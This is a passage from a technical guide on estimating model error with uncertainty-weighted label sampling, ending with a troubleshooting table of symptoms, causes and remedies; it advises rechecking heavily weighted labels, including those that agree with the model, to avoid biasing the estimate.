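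The hospital should have another pharmacist check the labels with the largest weights, including those that agree with the model, rather than copy this fix by deleting every surprising result. About a third of the 136 labels correctly showed that the model had made a mistake. Checking only the disagreements would bias the result in the model's favour, because it would correct only the labelling mistakes that make the model look worse.

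### Symptoms and remedies

| Symptom | Likely cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Many scores at or near zero | Overconfidence, or too few sampled answers | Set a minimum probability, or put them in their own stratum |
| Scores nearly equal | Tuning or wording has narrowed the ratios | Use strata for testing |
| High entropy but one meaning | Rewording | Score meanings or a short conclusion |
| Score follows answer length | Summing, or entropy that falls along the answer | Subtract the fitted trend |
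| Pilot AUROC near 0.5 | Score unrelated to errors | Sample uniformly |
| Pilot errors with very low scores | Confident mistakes | Raise the minimum, use strata, or try a surrogate from another family |
| One label dominates the estimate | Very large weight, or a wrong label | Check the label and report the estimate as unreliable |
| Training gain no larger than with random choice | Uncertain examples teach the model little | Choose at random |
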